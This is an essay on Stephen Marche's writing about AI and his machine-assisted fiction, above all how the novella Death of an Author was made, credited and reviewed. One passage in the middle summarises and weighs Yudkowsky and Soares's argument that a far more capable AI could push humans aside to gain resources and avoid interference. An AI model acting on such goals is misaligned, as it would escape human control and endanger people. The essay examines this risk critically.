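People have noticed the technology, but its use is still hard to spot in a particular essay. A student writing in The Point reports that most students now use AI to "offload all the preliminary thinking", down to rebuttals for class discussion, and that overworked teaching assistants suspect nothing, though this is one person's impression. Scholars were still arguing about first principles in the spring of 2026. In April, Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) disputed the editor Daniel Kodsi's defence of AI drafting as one more outside support, like a dictionary or a style guide. A month later Herzog (2026), in *The text is not the product*, wrote that AI was forcing academics to rethink the assumption that their job is to produce texts and to teach students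 to do the same. Marche was wrong about how long people would take to notice the technology, but his estimate of how long they would take to agree on a response may still prove right.

### Fear, hype and replacement

Marche has been both alarmed and reassuring about AI, sometimes in the same essay. In *The Imitation of Consciousness* he dismissed the fear of artificial general intelligence, which he equated with machine sentience, as one people had learned from movies. He called such a machine "as remote as interstellar travel". He took the fear of manipulation seriously. OpenAI had asked early users of GPT-3 to keep it away from political speech, and he thought the company was right to be afraid. In his own, more modest example, an advertiser fills the Facebook birdwatching groups he belongs to with artificial members who praise a particular lens whenever cameras come up, and he has no way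 of knowing. He expected readers to ask every day whether a conscious being had produced what they were reading.

By September 2022 he was trying to separate the technology from its marketing. Slashdot's *Will AI Really Perform Transformative, Disruptive Miracles?* reproduces passages of "Of God and Machines" in which he complains that companies call any automated process artificial intelligence, a practice he places in the tradition of WeWork and Theranos. But he also writes that "magic is coming, and it's coming for all of us". He includes a paragraph predicting increasingly powerful surveillance states and weapons systems, then reveals that GPT-3 wrote nearly all of it. He concludes that AI is "a continuation" of what people already are, and suggests that fear of it may be as misplaced as the early optimism about the internet.

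By the time he spoke to Penn in May 2023, Marche had lost patience with fear of AI. He said the public was in "a panic spiral" and that AI was a tool that was "not gonna replace anyone", just as Photoshop had not replaced designers. He said it would replace "rote linguistic tasks", such as writing a professor's letter of recommendation, which already follows a formula. He thought it ludicrous that a studio executive could get a usable screenplay out of ChatGPT, though he added that a machine could easily have written *John Wick 4*. He believed that people turn to artistic language to feel a human being behind it, and that this would never change.

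Three years later the line between rote work and literature looks less secure. In October 2026, according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026), the journalist Vauhini Vara suggested in The Atlantic that "The Blue Fighter", a short story that had won the Caine Prize, was probably written using AI. The case counts against Marche's confidence that readers can feel the human being, though it does not show a machine replacing a writer, because Vara's suggestion is unproven and a person still chose to write and submit the story. Either experienced judges felt a human presence and were at least partly mistaken, or a writer has been wrongly suspected of using AI. In both cases people are now asking the question that Marche predicted in 2021, and his worried prediction has proved more accurate than his confidence.

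Marche also objected to talk of catastrophe. He told Penn that Silicon Valley "uses doom as a promotional mechanism", since a company that warns that its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Since 2017 he had heard that the trucking industry was about to disappear and that China had a language model with superhuman abilities. To stay sane, he had adopted two rules: not to believe a claim about AI until he saw it for himself, and to believe it once he had.

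The suspicion is reasonable when the person giving the warning has something to sell, but it does not apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want companies to stop building advanced AI. First Things' *AI as Liberation* calls their argument "serious and nuanced", though it bluntly summarizes it as machines bent on performing better getting rid of the slow, power-hungry humans in their way. In outline, they argue that developers train these systems without being able to specify exactly what the systems will end up pursuing. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system far more capable than people could have reason to push them aside, even without malice.

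Critics can dispute several steps of the argument, especially the assumption that training produces such single-minded goals. But the argument does not require a conscious machine, so Marche's point that nobody understands consciousness does not refute it. Neither does his first rule, to wait and see. Waiting was a safe way to deal with boasts about driverless trucks because he lost nothing by being late, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a danger that people might recognise only when they could no longer do anything about it.

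## Fiction made with language models, and who its author is

While he was writing these essays, Marche was also using language models to write fiction. In 2021, the year after "Krishna and Arjuna", he published *The Thing on the Phone* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. It is a horror story about a former governor of the Bank of England whose daughter nearly bites off a teacher's thumb and will not let go of her phone. Marche wrote it that February with Sudowrite. According to a note above the text, he used the program's "Wormhole", "Twist", "Character" and "Description" buttons at least once each, and the result is 17.1 percent computer-generated. Readers cannot check the figure, because nothing in the story shows which words came from the program. Sudowrite may well have written the description of branches rustling "in the spring and summer breeze", since the story takes place in winter.

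Marche gave the programs much more to do in "Autotuned Love Story", which Literary Hub published in 2022. He had Cohere's models imitate Thomas Browne, Eileen Chang, Dickens, Shakespeare, Chekhov and Hemingway, among others, as well as anthologies of love stories and of Chinese nature poetry. He asked for sentences and paragraphs about a marketplace, love at first sight, and the life that follows from it. He then put the passages he liked into Sudowrite, which generated more text from them. In the finished story, two strangers meet at an umbrella stall, lose each other in the crowd, and either never meet again or spend a life together. The joins between the passages are visible, as when the market has a video games stall but one of the lovers goes on to manage a railway branch line, like a character in Chekhov.

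*An AI-Assisted Love Story & the Future of Machine Creativity*, which ran on the Radical Ventures blog, is a shorter version of the Literary Hub essay. In it, Marche praised Cohere's models. The post disclosed that Radical had invested in Cohere, but readers might still discount his praise a little for that reason.

### Writing *Death of an Author*

In January 2023 Jacob Weisberg, the chief executive of Pushkin Industries, called Marche and asked him to produce a novel that AI would "write". The novel would be about 25,000 words long, and a computer had to generate 95 percent of the text. The novel also had to be excellent, because readers could already get dull machine prose themselves. Marche described the job in The Atlantic on May 9, the day Pushkin released *Death of an Author* as an audiobook and ebook.

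Marche worked out the plot himself, away from the computer. Somebody has shot Peggy Firmin, a celebrated Canadian novelist who had been working with an AI company. Gus Dupin, a professor who studies her books, is invited to a funeral at which she will deliver her own eulogy, and soon becomes a suspect. According to The Varsity, a University of Toronto student newspaper, the story owes much to the Sherlock Holmes case "The Problem of Thor Bridge". In that case, the wife of a magnate named Neil Gibson lies dead on a bridge, shot in the head, with no gun near her. Firmin dies the same way, and the billionaire in Marche's novella is also called Neil Gibson. Dwight Garner missed the Holmes connection in his New York Times review, which the NZ Herald reprinted, and took the name as a tribute to two science fiction writers.

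Marche used ChatGPT to produce blocks of prose. He told Penn that a prompt had to be extremely specific. He would ask for a paragraph that mixed simple and compound-complex sentences of varying length, add five or six adjectives describing the style, and finish with the information the paragraph should contain. In one 37-word prompt, which he quotes in The Atlantic, he asks for an article in the style of the Toronto Star and says only that Firmin was a Canadian writer and that somebody murdered her on a bridge on the Leslie Street Spit on August 14, with no witnesses.

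The opening chapter, which Wired printed as *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery*, contains a news report with all these facts, though it comes from the television station CP24. The report is about 280 words long and adds a wound in the right temple, some cyclists who find the body, and an agent named Beverly Bookman, who comments after saying she has no comment. Marche must have asked for some of this, because the missing gun matters to the plot. Much of the rest is standard padding for a news report, such as the shocked literary community and the friends who are quick to express their condolences.

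He then pasted the text into Sudowrite, where he could expand, shorten or rephrase it. He told the program to make almost every passage "more active" or "more conversational". He used Cohere for striking lines. He gave its model about fifteen examples of good images, asked for a new one, and refreshed the screen until he saw something he liked. This produced the line "The smell of coffee was like fog burning off a field." Marche thought all the best lines in the book came from Cohere.

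Marche found the programs weak at basic narrative but "shockingly good" at imitating kinds of speech, and he planned scenes to suit them. After Firmin's death, Gus receives a long, empty message of condolence from the head of his department. In the next sentence we learn that she "relished the cruelty of boilerplate". The joke, one of the better ones in the chapter, turns ChatGPT's most familiar fault into a trait of the character.

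### Why asking for Chandler did not produce Chandler

Marche first wanted the book to sound like the crime novelist Jim Thompson, but he could not explain Thompson's irony to a machine. He thought he could explain Raymond Chandler, whose prose he described as driving and forceful, with flashes of beauty. But when he simply asked for Chandler, he got a sentence he called cheesy, about a woman lying motionless on a bridge in a "city of lost souls".

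An indirect route to Chandler's style worked better because, Marche explained, Chandler himself had never set out to sound like Chandler. Marche asked ChatGPT to describe a murder scene in the style of Chinese nature poetry, then had Sudowrite make the passage active, make it conversational, and finally rewrite it in Hemingway's style.

This is a good observation about style, and the way language models learn makes it plausible. A model learns what usually appears alongside a name, and much of what appears alongside Chandler's is parody, homage and blurbs, so asking for Chandler tends to produce the features people already associate with him. Marche instead asked for the elements of the style separately. The poetry supplied close attention to physical things, the next two instructions supplied movement and a speaking voice, and Hemingway supplied short, plain sentences. To do this, Marche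 had to know what Chandler's prose is made of.

But there is little evidence that the indirect route worked. Marche printed the bad sentence without a good one for comparison, and he was the only judge of the difference. In *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, a commentary for Wired, the novelist Tom Comitta thought the finished prose was closer to Dan Brown's than to Chandler's. The indirect route seems to have helped Marche avoid pastiche, but the prose still didn't read like Chandler's.

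### What 95 percent measures

The 95 percent figure is the machine-written share of the words on the page. In a book of 25,000 words, that means Marche wrote about 1,250. The figure does not count the plot, the prompts, the order of the scenes, or the text he generated and rejected. By the same measure, "Twinkle Twinkle" would be zero percent machine-written, although Marche revised that story until it met the criteria of SciFiQ, a tool that compared his drafts with 50 science fiction stories.

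Pushkin Industries, the publisher, blurred the question of authorship in its announcement of *Death of an Author* (2023), which credited 95 percent of the writing to AI and 5 percent to Marche, "who skillfully crafted the story outline and machine prompts". The outline and prompts do not appear in the book, so they cannot be 5 percent of its words. It is also unclear how to count a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote from Marche's facts, Sudowrite rephrased on his instructions, and Marche then cut by half. The percentage split fairly describes a rule Marche set himself, but it is a poor measure of who did the work.

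### Marche's claim to be the author

Marche considered the novella his because he had planned it in detail, written the instructions and chosen what to keep. Above all, he could recognise a polished sentence, a skill he credited to a doctorate that made him read English literature from the year 900 onwards. He compared the work to that of a hip-hop producer, who need not play the drums but must know "the entire history of beats and hooks". In 1973 DJ Kool Herc used two turntables to repeat the best part of a funk record. Marche points out that this was as derivative as music can be, yet it led to a new art form.

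Marche was less sure whose name to put on the cover. At first he wanted his own, since nobody says a camera took a photographer's pictures. He then decided that the comparison was inexact and that it would be false to say he wrote the book. He concluded that he was legally the author, "but a machine wrote it based on my instructions". ChatGPT suggested the pen name Aidan Marchine, and he wished he had thought of it. He told The New York Times that he was "100 percent" the creator of the work, and then that he "didn't create the words", a remark Comitta found striking.

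Comitta thought the pen name was a mistake because a language model is a tool, and giving it credit turns serious work into a gimmick. Comitta's own novel, *The Nature Book*, consists entirely of descriptions of nature taken from 300 other novels, so a book whose author did not write its sentences did not seem strange to Comitta.

Marche told Penn that the novella was "very much a work of my intentionality" and that nobody else could or would have made it. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish that he is the author, because the novella would not exist without Weisberg either, and commissioning a book doesn't make a publisher its author.

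The comparison with hip-hop is stronger, because it shows that people can make something new by choosing and arranging what others have made. It gives less support to Marche's claim that no one else is entitled to the work. He was right to reject the simple charge of plagiarism, since language models seldom copy a passage whole. But a hip-hop producer knows whose record he is sampling and generally needs permission to release the result, whereas Marche has no way of tracing whose sentences contributed to the line about coffee.

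Marche's claim to authorship is also hard to reconcile with his earlier view. In 2022 he wrote that "Autotuned Love Story" "certainly isn't mine", and added, "I built it but it's not my love story." Yet he had chosen the story's styles and themes and selected its passages, and the same essay already compared the artist who works with AI to a hip-hop producer. He later used the same comparison to support the opposite conclusion about a work made a year after the story.

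The change is partly reasonable, because he planned *Death of an Author* in advance and gave exact orders, while the love story grew out of whatever the models offered. When he disowned the love story, he may also have meant only that it did not express his feelings. But he had chosen the texts that Cohere's models imitated for it. *The Language of the Digital Air* (Colella, 2025) explains that the literary scholar Hannes Bajohr ranks authorship by how far the person stands from the finished text. Someone who selects a model's training data stands closer than someone who can only write prompts for a commercial chatbot. By that measure, Marche had more control over the models behind the love story, which he disowned, than over those behind *Death of an Author*.

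### When a person only chooses

The coffee simile is a useful test of authorship because Marche neither wrote nor planned it. He supplied a request and some examples, then refreshed the screen until he was satisfied. The line is his if recognising a good line is enough to make someone its author, though an editor who picks one poem out of a hundred submissions has not written that poem.

Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich, who edited another 2023 book, *I Am Code*, were more modest about claiming authorship. They had an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, generate poems, told it which ones they liked, and printed their selection without changing a word. Colella quotes Morgenthau's conclusion that they had certainly influenced the poems but were "not convinced we wrote them".

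Comitta disagrees, and likens choosing one output over another to the art of Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a factory-made urinal. But Duchamp's contribution was the decision to exhibit the urinal, and he did not claim to have designed it. Marche is likewise responsible for putting that simile in that scene. Over a whole novella, such decisions, together with the plot, make him the author of the book, though not of each sentence in it. He told The New York Times something close to this.

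The US Copyright Office draws a similar line. Its January 2025 report concluded that prompts alone do not give people enough control over the output of current AI systems to make them its authors. It compared revising a prompt and trying again to re-rolling dice, and Marche got his simile about coffee in much the same way. The Office does accept claims to the parts a person wrote or creatively altered, and to a creative selection and arrangement of machine-made material. On that reasoning, Marche could claim the novella as an arrangement, along with the 1,250 or so words he wrote himself, but nobody would own the simile. He had told Penn in 2023 that the law was "a totally gray area" and that other people would work it out. Comitta worried that crediting the machine would help those who want to deny such books copyright. But the Office bases its decision on who controlled the wording, so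 putting Marche's name on the cover would not have changed what he could claim.

### What readers made of it

*Death of an Author* received far more attention than most novellas. Garner called it "arguably the first halfway readable AI novel". He thought it was clever, but it left him feeling hollow, and he compared most of the prose to a Wikipedia entry. He quoted the coffee simile as an example of the book's mostly unsuccessful figurative language. But he found the comparison with hip-hop convincing and expected the writers with the most taste and knowledge to do best with AI. In Slate, Laura Miller called it "pretty good!", which Marche quoted with evident satisfaction.

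Comitta liked it most, calling it an exciting read and the best example so far of what a writer could do with a language model. The faults Comitta noticed arose largely because ChatGPT could produce only about 600 words at a time and did not keep track of the whole book. Descriptions repeat, and a fictional Michael Ondaatje twice has hair that radiates a soft aura. Gus also seems not to know a major fact about the life of the writer he has studied for years. Comitta thought it was another slip for such a staid professor to call his estranged wife "wifey". In the opening chapter, at least, he only still has her number saved under that name in his phone, which is a rather good detail about a man who has not signed his divorce papers.

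The novelist Lincoln Michel was less impressed. Writing in Public Seminar a week after publication, he admired Marche for putting his theory to the test and thought the ideas were clever, but found the dialogue generic and the prose without personality. Michel had read only the opening chapter, but his main objection does not depend on the rest. He argued that the world already has more noir novels than anyone can read, so a machine that can produce a plausible one is a technical achievement but hardly an artistic one. He wanted writers to find out what chatbots can do that people cannot.

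Marche had proposed much the same rule himself in 2022, and his detective story breaks it by borrowing a Sherlock Holmes plot. He told The Varsity that the book was derivative and also "probably" the most original published that year. If so, the originality lay in how he made it. Boston Review's reviewer reached that conclusion, calling the story "fine, if formulaic" and the process groundbreaking, and described Marche as more like a product manager or story editor than an author. The reviewer much preferred Sean Michaels's *Do You Remember Being Born?*, a novel in which the machine supplies only occasional words and phrases, each marked with shading.

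*AI Book review*, a blog post about the whole novella, called the writing "brisk if superficial" and praised the solution to the mystery. It also raised the question of how much work it took to get a good sentence this way, compared with just writing one. Marche has not answered that question. He told Penn the method was no easier than ordinary writing, but he has not published the prompts or the discarded text.

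All these reviewers knew that a machine had written most of the book, which probably affected their judgment. Colella cites an experiment by Porter and Machery (2024) in which people rated poems lower when told that AI had generated them. The machine's role is also why newspapers reviewed a short ebook published under a new pseudonym. Colella, writing two years later when the novelty had worn off, called the novella "rather clanky" and thought that Marche's afterword made it seem better than it was.

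Pushkin advertised the machine's share of *Death of an Author* as the main attraction, so buyers had no reason to feel deceived. The literary disputes of 2026 are about writers accused of using AI without declaring it. In September the Goncourt Academy dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* from the shortlist for France's most prestigious literary prize, after an anonymous account on X alleged that AI had written almost all of it. *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026) reports that Orélien denies using AI and that his publisher says he finished a draft in 2019. Jamir Nazir's winning story for the Commonwealth prize drew similar suspicions, but an official inquiry cleared him. In October El País reported that the detection program Pangram attributed 99 percent of *Donde el agua trabaja*, a prize-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, to AI. According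 to *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026), he denies it, and his publisher, Almadía, upheld the award in November after examining materials he had provided. Pangram's 99 percent is an estimate from the finished text, whereas Marche's 95 percent was his own report of how he had worked.
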